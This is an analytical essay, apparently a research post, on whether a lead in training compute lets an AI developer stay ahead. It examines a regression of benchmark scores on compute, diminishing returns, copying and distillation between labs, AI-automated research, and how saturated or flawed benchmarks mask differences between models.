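ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's adjusted score, so the left side is the log-odds of that score. C is the model's training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The term δ has one value for each of three release periods and captures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν has one value for each developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is the remainder for each individual model, and β₀ is a constant.

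The fitted value of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score from 50 to 69 percent, or from 80 to 90 percent.

Dividing any of the other effects by β expresses it in terms of compute. For example, δ is 0.692 for the last period relative to the first, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period, which began in July 2024, to get the same score. The estimate for the period in between is 0.702. It is hard to believe that all the shared progress had happened by then, as this fit implies.

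Mertens and colleagues do find that some developers get more out of their compute than others. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. The estimates for frontier companies are much less certain. OpenAI's estimated effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and Anthropic's is 0.74 with a standard error of 0.66, so we can't tell from the data which of the two used compute better.

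Models from the same developer also differ a lot in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile did as well as one at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times the compute. Specialization probably accounts for some of this gap, since a model tuned for one job may do worse on a general exam.

The finding most relevant to scale leadership concerns the top of the range. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their data for the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best for the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The adjusted score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, and they divided the change in log-odds like this:

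| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 |

By their figures, training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, more than enough to account for the whole improvement. They also calculated that compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Their headline figure of 80 to 90 percent refers to these shares.

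Methods mattered much more for models trained with less compute. The compute a major developer needed to reach an adjusted score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 FLOP for an Nvidia model. With small developers included, the drop was about 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how mainly helps developers build smaller models that perform well for their size, and that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

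### Growth over time is a different question

Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 came out about a year and a half apart, so comparing them can help explain why the best models improved over time, but not why one company's model was better than a rival's on the same day.

Compute explains much less of the variation in scores when the comparison includes all 809 models. It accounts for 32 percent, and the equation's measures of compute, release period and developer together leave 47 percent unexplained. Among models from major developers, compute accounts for 45 percent.

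Rivals at the frontier don't differ by a factor of 5,000 either. With β at 0.79, a twofold lead in training compute adds 0.24 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 80 percent to 83.5 percent. The 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same developer adds 1.27, over five times as much.

Suppose two equally skilled developers each release one model, and individual models vary along a bell curve as wide as the one in the data. By a rough calculation, a developer with twice the other's compute would have the better model about 63 percent of the time, and one with ten times the compute about 87 percent of the time. Flagship models probably vary less, because developers take more care over them, and that would improve the bigger spender's odds in both cases. But a company with twice its rival's compute should still expect to have the weaker model fairly often.

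On the other hand, the equation probably misses much of the benefit of a large fleet. It counts only the compute used to train each model, which at OpenAI was about a tenth of R&D compute spending. If experiments with the rest led to a better training recipe, the equation would attribute the improvement to the developer or the individual model instead of to compute. It would also miss the advantage of a company that can afford to train several candidates and release the best one. The equation could therefore understate the value of leading in scale, and it is hard to know by how much without data on fleets.

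### The compute figures

Outsiders don't know how much compute went into most closed models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on the website LifeArchitect.ai for estimates of size and training data, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The frontier result depends heavily on one of these models, GPT-4.5.

One estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4×10^27. That is eight times the compute of the largest known training run, Grok 4's. Epoch AI's own estimate, which it labels low-precision, is only 6.4×10^25 FLOP, about a sixtieth as much.

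The higher figure, 4×10^27 FLOP, is also hard to reconcile with the hardware. The largest cluster in the cost estimates for GPT-4.5 was 100,000 H100s, and the longest duration was 165 days. Running without interruption at the chip's full advertised speed for 8-bit arithmetic, that cluster would perform 2.8×10^27 FLOP in that time. Real training runs are much slower, so the higher figure is almost certainly wrong.

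The slope, β, is also uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers into two halves by training compute, β was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. If the lower value is right for the frontier, a twofold lead in compute raises a score of 80 percent to only 82 percent. The following table recalculates how much of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 came from compute, with the rest of the fit unchanged.

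| Gain in log-odds from tenfold compute | GPT-4.5 at 4×10^27 FLOP | GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (all models) | 2.9 (115% of the improvement) | 1.5 (59%) |
| 0.47 (larger models) | 1.7 (68%) | 0.9 (35%) |

Epoch AI's estimate would also explain an odd result in the original breakdown. GPT-4.5 did so much worse than its supposed compute implied that Mertens and colleagues needed an individual effect of −1.3 to account for the gap. They read this as a sign that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. But overstating its compute sixtyfold would produce a spurious penalty of about 1.4, so the overstatement may account for the whole effect.

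Better data might well give a steeper slope, because errors in the compute figures tend to flatten a fitted line, and the figures are least accurate for the large closed models. Using Epoch AI's figures instead would bring its own problem, because some of them are estimated from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

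The data for the first period evidently leave out GPT-4, or Llama 2 70B would not have come out on top. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Llama 2, and it was much the stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B, and that GPT-4.5 took three times as much as GPT-4. Grok 3, the largest training run in the period the study covers, used about 22 times as much as GPT-4. The 5,000-fold growth is therefore in large part the result of starting from a model well behind the frontier and using an estimate for the final model that is far too high.

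### How well the result holds up

Mertens and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. This left 793 models, of which DeepSeek V3 was the best in the last period, with an adjusted score of 73.2 percent. Compute was still the largest source of improvement, contributing 1.5 to the log-odds.

This check is less reassuring than it sounds because the published table is inconsistent. The four contributions add up to 1.2, but the table lists their total as 2.5, and the change calculated from the scores is 1.8. The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also looks wrong. Mertens and colleagues give it as 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6×10^25, but Epoch AI estimates that all the training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, took only 4×10^24 FLOP.

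The discrepancy probably comes from counting all of V3's 671 billion parameters in the 6ND rule. V3 is a sparse model that uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and only those should count. Including the rest would inflate the result about 18-fold, which is close to the discrepancy. With Epoch AI's figure, compute's contribution falls to roughly 0.55, less than a third of the improvement.

The results held up better in other checks. They hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues altered the shape of the S-curve, divided time into quarters or used a smooth trend, or added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. The team also found no sign that β was falling over time. A second benchmark, a set of hard math problems called MATH Level 5, gave similar results, with compute responsible for about three quarters of the best models' scores. On that test, shared progress was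 worth 11 times the compute, and the spread between models from the same developer grew to 186-fold. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the statistical method, but they all use the same compute figures, so they can't correct errors in those figures.

The sample also provides less independent evidence than the total of 809 models suggests. Most come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, where 770 entries were built on 211 base models. Many entries are therefore variations on the same original training run, and Mertens and colleagues gave each modified version the token count of its base model. Only 61 models are larger ones from major developers, the group that matters most here.

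Reasoning models are mostly missing from the study by Mertens and colleagues, who left out ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. When they added the ten back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The data also stop in March 2025, when these models were still fairly new, so the study leaves out much of what seems to have driven the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

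The big spenders may still have an advantage despite that gap, because reinforcement learning and long answers also use a lot of compute, and a developer with a large fleet of chips can do more of both. But the gap does make a slope fitted to older models a poor guide to the contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026.

Even after these corrections, the study's results suggest that a developer with very little compute is unlikely to be at the frontier. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute falls behind by about as much as the whole field gained from shared progress between 2023 and early 2025. This is consistent with Ho's view of the smaller Chinese companies. When one rival's budget is only twice the other's, the results suggest that the bigger spender is more likely to have the stronger model, but this is far from certain.

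### If AI does the research

A modest lead could still become a large one if AI takes over AI research, a possibility Ho calls a wildcard. A company with more chips could run more copies of its best model as researchers, and so improve its methods faster than its rivals. The gap in capability would then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. As of April 2026, Ho thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

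Suppose a leader has twice its rival's compute and both improve their methods threefold a year. The leader keeps a twofold advantage in effective compute indefinitely. If the extra chips let it improve its methods fourfold a year instead, the advantage compounds, growing to 2.7 after one year, 3.6 after two and 4.7 after three. Extra chips could have this effect if AI did the research, because a company could then double its number of researchers by buying more chips, which it can't do with excellent human scientists.

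Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley in August 2026 that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, was the central reason for the industry's capital spending. *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, a Chinese-language report by 鲍, puts Google's spending on AI data centers and equipment at about $200 billion for the year. Sekhon admitted that AI revenue did not yet justify the spending and that AI was still far from redesigning itself. But it could already help design parts of new models, which he compared to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines. At the same conference, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, guessed that full recursive self-improvement would arrive in 2027 or 2028.

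Outsiders have had trouble measuring how far AI research has been automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. It notes that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the available data are benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much work AI does inside a company or whether progress speeds up as a result. It proposes tracking both directly.

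Google DeepMind has given two accounts of AI's role in its research that are hard to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here covers AI helping scientists design, train and debug new models.

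Both statements could be true, because Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. AI can help greatly with parts of a job without making the whole job much faster. If it speeds up half the work tenfold and doesn't change the other half, the whole project goes less than twice as fast. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But the formal assessment found no significant effect on the speed of research, and it is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview. As of December 2026, compounding is a reasonable forecast, but there is little public evidence that it has started.

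If it does start, the company with the most chips could benefit most. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips, possibly for weeks. A company with twice the chips could run twice as many experiments, and its advantage would grow as the other steps got faster.

The quality of the AI researcher also matters. A company with a better model might improve faster than a rival with twice the chips, especially if the rival needs most of its chips to serve customers. Compounding would then lock in the lead of the company with the better combination of model and spare compute, which need not be the biggest spender.

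## The case that a lead in compute wears away

AI that does research might widen a lead in compute, but other forces make the lead less valuable. Each extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement, rivals copy methods that work, weaker models can learn from the answers of stronger ones, and any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. A developer could therefore keep its full advantage in chips and still lose much of the benefit.

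### Diminishing returns

In 2023, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65 to 75 percent. It projected that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80 percent and a trillion-dollar model 90 percent. People had already beaten those figures by using existing models in cleverer ways. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve of the same shape to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On that curve, each of the last tenfold increases in compute adds only one or two points.

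*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses diminishing returns to predict how competition between developers will develop. It considers two hypothetical developers that each start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One never spends more than that, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Each year, both get hardware that does 1.4 times as much work per dollar and methods that make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the big spender's 14-fold.

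Loss follows a simplified version of the Chinchilla law, where C is effective compute:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

The irreducible part, 1.7, is the same for both developers, so only the second term affects which one is ahead. This table gives that term for each year.

| Year | Big spender's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Big spender's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
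| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 10.7 |

The difference in loss peaks after ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) years, or about 3.3, and then shrinks. By year 15, the big spender would be paying $195 billion for a single training run, and its loss would be only 0.03 lower than that of a developer still spending $1,000. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent, and with an exponent close to Kaplan and colleagues' original value, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

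Frontier developers all keep spending more, so a fixed ratio between their compute describes them better than a fixed budget of $1,000. Suppose one developer always has ten times the effective compute of another, and both amounts grow 14-fold a year. If the follower starts at 10^24 FLOP, its loss is 0.061 higher than the leader's. The difference falls to 0.041 after one year and 0.008 after five. In this calculation, the gap shrinks because both developers have less and less loss left to remove, not because better methods help the follower more than the leader.

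Whether this means that the lead has worn away depends on the measure. In the table, the small developer's reducible loss starts equal to the big spender's and ends more than ten times as large. The small developer also falls further behind in time, and in year 10 it has only just reached the loss that the big spender had in year 5.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2026) shows when the original conclusion holds. It proves that the gap always vanishes in the long run on a measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow growth.

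The length of task that a model can complete has no obvious ceiling. If a model makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability ε, it has a probability q of finishing a task of n steps, where

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

A leader that errs on 5 percent of steps has a 50 percent chance of completing about 14 steps without an error, and a follower that errs on 10 percent has the same chance of completing about 7. If the error rates later fall to 0.1 and 0.5 percent, the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.4, but at the same 50 percent chance the leader can now complete 693 steps and the follower 138. A programmer who wants to hand over a whole project would notice the difference between the two models, but one who checks the model's work every few minutes barely would.

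Gundlach and colleagues had raised a related doubt about their own model, which assumes that developers are all training AI systems to predict the same body of human text. They were unsure whether the model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, where a developer chooses what its AI learns next. The doubt is serious because those methods now matter so much.

### Copying an idea

Reasoning models show how quickly a good idea can spread. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, with a fuller version in December, and kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had trained it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, and o1 solved 79.2 percent. On the 2025 problems, o1 solved 80 percent and R1 solved 75 percent. Epoch AI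 estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

DeepSeek's main training method was simple. For each problem, the training program collected 16 attempts from the model, checked the final answers, and raised the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. An early version of the model, trained without human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME.

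Just knowing that an approach works can save a follower a lot of money, because it no longer has to worry about a dead end. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half as much compute to train.

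But a company that copies the leader still has to train a model. Ho suggests that the training run takes three months, during which the leader keeps improving, and that finding out which details matter takes additional time. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the gap between the two releases understates how far behind DeepSeek was.

DeepSeek also needed a fairly large model to make the idea work. Its first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. It saw gains when it moved to models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. A laboratory that knew the method but could afford only the small models might have concluded that the method didn't work.

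Rich companies can copy too, and they may do it faster. Ho heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is only a rumor, but it is plausible because a company with plenty of chips can start testing a rival's idea right away. Copying therefore narrows the gaps among large developers more than it helps small ones reach the frontier.

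### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could help a follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The term originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so followers train on the models' written answers instead.

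Some of the clearest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples, or around 4 billion tokens by Ho's estimate, and trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on them. It used no reinforcement learning on these models. This table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt on AIME 2024, on a 500-problem version of the MATH test, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

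| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen with its own reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

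Even the smallest distilled model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on both math tests. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 9.3 on AIME and 74.6 on MATH. The last row is the most useful for judging rivalry. DeepSeek put a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without training it on R1's answers, and it scored well below the distilled model of the same size on all three tests. A developer with few chips can gain more from training on another company's answers than from a long reinforcement learning run of its own.

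The savings are smaller than they look, since Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the Qwen models. The students also lost much more on GPQA, a science test, than on MATH, which is easier. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's MATH score but got only a third of the GPQA questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. OpenAI's "mini" models have a similar weakness. According to Ho, they often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of facts, although voters preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

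The gain from training on another model's reasoning also depends on how hard the task is. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning written by the smaller commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The model scored 52 to 55 percent on grade-school math, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone. On the harder MATH test, it scored 12 to 16 percent, compared with 11 percent.

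Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, offers a broader test of how much compute distillation saves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size with about a sixth of the training tokens. An updated version scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, ahead of Qwen 3's 70.9, but trailed it by 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA and by 86.4 to 88.8 on MMLU. Distillation was only one part of the training method, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

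Even that may be generous, because counting tokens leaves out the computing needed to produce them. By Ettinger and colleagues' figures, training the original 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 million H100-hours. Nathan Lambert, one of its developers, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team also used millions of GPU-hours on a supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits, for synthetic data. A company that buys its answers from a rival is partly paying to use the rival's chips.

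### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three developers had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

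In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a stronger claim in a joint US cybersecurity advisory. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the original three, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as groundless and called distillation a common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

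We can't tell how much the models improved from the large number of exchanges alone. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic also has a stake in the question, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China.

Lambert's estimate is more informative because he has built such datasets himself. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that the other two companies could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with about 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubted it was crucial to the Chinese models' abilities.

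Reinforcement learning requires a model's own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, gives a model a head start on problems it could barely solve, but after that most of the gains come from reinforcement learning. Without access to American models, Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the examples, as American companies already do. Later in 2026, Lambert (writing as natolambert) judged in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was becoming less important as developers did more reinforcement learning. He added that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

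This makes it harder for a leader to protect its lead. It can still hide its model's reasoning, since a student model learns more from the full reasoning than from a summary, or keep its best model from the public. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would set laboratories back only temporarily, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology companies. Followers can also learn from open-weight models. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

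### The falling cost of a fixed ability

A developer can match an earlier frontier model for less than the leader spent, even without seeing a rival's answers. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions, the cost of reaching a given loss falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. At that rate, matching a training run that cost $490 million, the estimate for Grok 4, would cost $125 million a year later, $32 million after two years and $8 million after three.

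The assumed rate looks reasonable. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress gave a 7.5-fold saving between periods about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year from methods alone. Their 50-fold saving was for a low score, so it may not apply at the frontier.

Customers on a fixed budget could catch up faster than developers. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can run for a given price grows ninefold a year. Under the Chinchilla law, a model ten times larger is trained with a hundred times the compute, so a modest fall in running costs gives the user access to a much stronger model. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been narrowing their gap with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, but the gap seemed constant or growing when the researchers compared models by size.

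A leader can use the same savings to train a better model, so the follower reaches a level that is no longer the frontier. For some jobs that doesn't matter. Fogelson and colleagues mention chess, where any cheap smartphone can beat the world champion and a stronger program would be wasted on most players. But if a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the leader can win it with a tiny advantage.

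### Following and overtaking

A rough calculation shows why a follower can stay close behind for years without getting ahead. If a leader has R times a follower's effective compute, and both grow by a factor of g each year, the follower needs ln R / ln g years to reach the leader's current level. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 14-fold annual growth, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is about ten and a half months behind. If distillation tripled the follower's effective compute, the lag would fall to about five and a half months. To overtake the leader, the follower would need a gain of more than tenfold that the leader couldn't match.

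Copying and distillation are unlikely to put a follower ahead of the leader, since both depend on work the leader has already done. A distilled model can still surpass the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic owned both models and could use versions of Opus that no outsider had seen.

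Overtaking is much easier when the budgets are close. In this calculation, a twofold disadvantage in compute means a lag of only about three months, and a method that doubles effective compute would cancel it. Anthropic had about half of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, so it could have made up the difference with one or two good ideas of its own, provided OpenAI was slow to adopt them.

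## The case that saturated tests hide a lasting lead

A developer that trails the leader by three months should still score lower on a good test. On many well-known tests, though, the top few models now score within a point or two of each other. The followers may have caught up, but the scores would look much the same if the lead had not changed, because a leader that already answers almost every question correctly has little room to score higher.

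### How a steady lead becomes a tiny gap

Suppose one developer always trains with ten times as much compute as its rival, and this always adds 0.79 to the log-odds of its score, as Mertens and colleagues estimated. Its odds of a right answer are then 2.2 times its rival's, and the gap between their scores depends on how high the rival's score is.

| Rival's score | Leader's score | Gap in points | Rival's errors per leader's error | Questions needed to detect the gap |
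|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.8% | 18.8 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 80% | 89.8% | 9.8 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 90% | 95.2% | 5.2 | 2.1 | 190 |
| 97% | 98.6% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 630 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1,900 |

The last column shows how many questions a test needs for the gap to reach the usual 95 percent threshold for statistical significance, treating the two scores as independent. As both models improve, the gap falls from 19 points to half a point, even though the leader still has ten times as much compute. The ratio of the two models' errors grows slightly.

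This table is an illustration that extrapolates a fitted coefficient well beyond its data. The best model in the study had an adjusted score of 84.6 percent, so nobody has shown that ten times the compute still adds 0.79 at 97 percent. With 0.47, the figure for larger models from major developers, the leader's advantage would be 11.5 points over a rival at 50 percent, 3.5 at 90 percent and 1.1 at 97 percent. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the gap narrows on any S-shaped curve as it flattens near 100 percent.

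Frontier rivals usually differ by much less than tenfold. A twofold lead adds only 5.9 points when the rival scores 50 percent, and 0.6 points when the rival scores 97 percent. Detecting the first gap takes about 550 questions, and the second about 5,200. Many popular benchmarks have only a few hundred.

A test can also be too hard. If the rival scores 5 percent, a leader with ten times the compute scores only about 10 percent. Tests separate models best when scores are near the middle of the range.

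None of this proves that a lead exists. Suppose two models get 485 and 488 questions right on a 500-question test, or 97.0 and 97.6 percent. At 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, that difference is worth about twice the compute. But given the sampling error, the result is consistent with anything from an 18-fold lead in compute to a nearly fivefold deficit. If both models had scored around 50 percent, the same number of questions would have given an estimate accurate to within a factor of about two either way. A near-tie at the top of an easy test is therefore poor evidence of whether the lead remains.

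### When the answer key is wrong

On real tests, a model that answered every question correctly would often score below 100 percent, because some of the official answers are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. They estimate that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have two right answers or none, and others are too unclear to answer. One econometrics question refers to a missing equation.

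A model that knew everything would therefore score roughly 93.5 percent on MMLU, or a little more if it matched some of the faulty answers. A model that scores 92 percent can gain only about one or two of the remaining eight points.

The weaker model can gain marks on the faulty questions that the stronger one loses. If every model lost those marks, the gaps between models would hardly change. But suppose the models in the table that score 97 and 98.6 percent get those scores on the sound questions. If the weaker one matches a quarter of the faulty answers by luck and the stronger one matches none, their overall scores are 92.3 and 92.2 percent, and the stronger model's tenfold lead in compute no longer shows.

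Memorizing the test could have a similar effect. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models sometimes matched the official answer at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest that the models may have seen those questions in training.

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 percent of the questions checked. Ten leading models had scored between 55 and 60 percent on it, but between 86 and 93 percent on the questions without errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, rose from 16th place to a four-way tie for first. But only 43 questions without errors were left, so a single answer separates Llama's 93 percent (40 right) from the 91 percent (39 right) of the models just behind it. The study is much better evidence that bad answer keys lower scores than that they hide the true order.

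Mistakes in MMLU-Pro and in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, also reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their questions, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). As models improve, faulty questions account for a larger share of their remaining errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of 103 image-recognition models, 42 to 48 percent of the errors made by each of the five most accurate models involved images with suspect labels.

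*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how bad tests can affect the measured gaps between current models. Experts checked six benchmarks, including some that Artificial Analysis uses in its Intelligence Index, and removed or repaired bad questions. The team then graded the answers again. The effect differed across three of the tests: CritPt, which consists of research-level problems; HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam; and PHYBench, which goes up to the level of the Physics Olympiad.

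| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, before | 28.6 | 32.3 | 17.7 | 14.6 |
| CritPt, after | 78.2 | 87.5 | 54.6 | 32.9 |
| HLE-Physics, before | 47.0 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 6.3 |
| HLE-Physics, after | 75.7 | 78.7 | 64.9 | 13.8 |
| PHYBench, before | 39.5 | 26.5 | 46.5 | 20.0 |
| PHYBench, after | 87.6 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 2.6 |

Flawed tests can hide a lead or create a false one. On CritPt and HLE-Physics, the gap between the best and worst of the three models more than doubled. On PHYBench it shrank, because most of the original 20-point gap came from an automatic grader that rejected correct formulas written in a different form from the official answer.

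The before and after scores don't cover the same questions, so the changes are only approximate. For HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the experts checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones was bound to help GPT-5.6-Sol more than its rivals. The CritPt result does not have this problem, but most of its improvement came from different grading, and the experts lacked the time or expertise to check 14 of the 70 problems.

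### Saturation and stagnation

Some people call a test saturated when models reach human level, others when scores stop rising. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition, under which the top models' scores must be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the test stagnant. The definition leaves out human performance because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

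The distinction matters because stagnation can end. The top models may all be stuck at similar scores until someone finds a better method, and then the test separates them again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example in slides presenting the paper.

Their saturation index compares the spread of the top scores with the statistical noise. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, and let n be the number of questions. The calculation has four steps:

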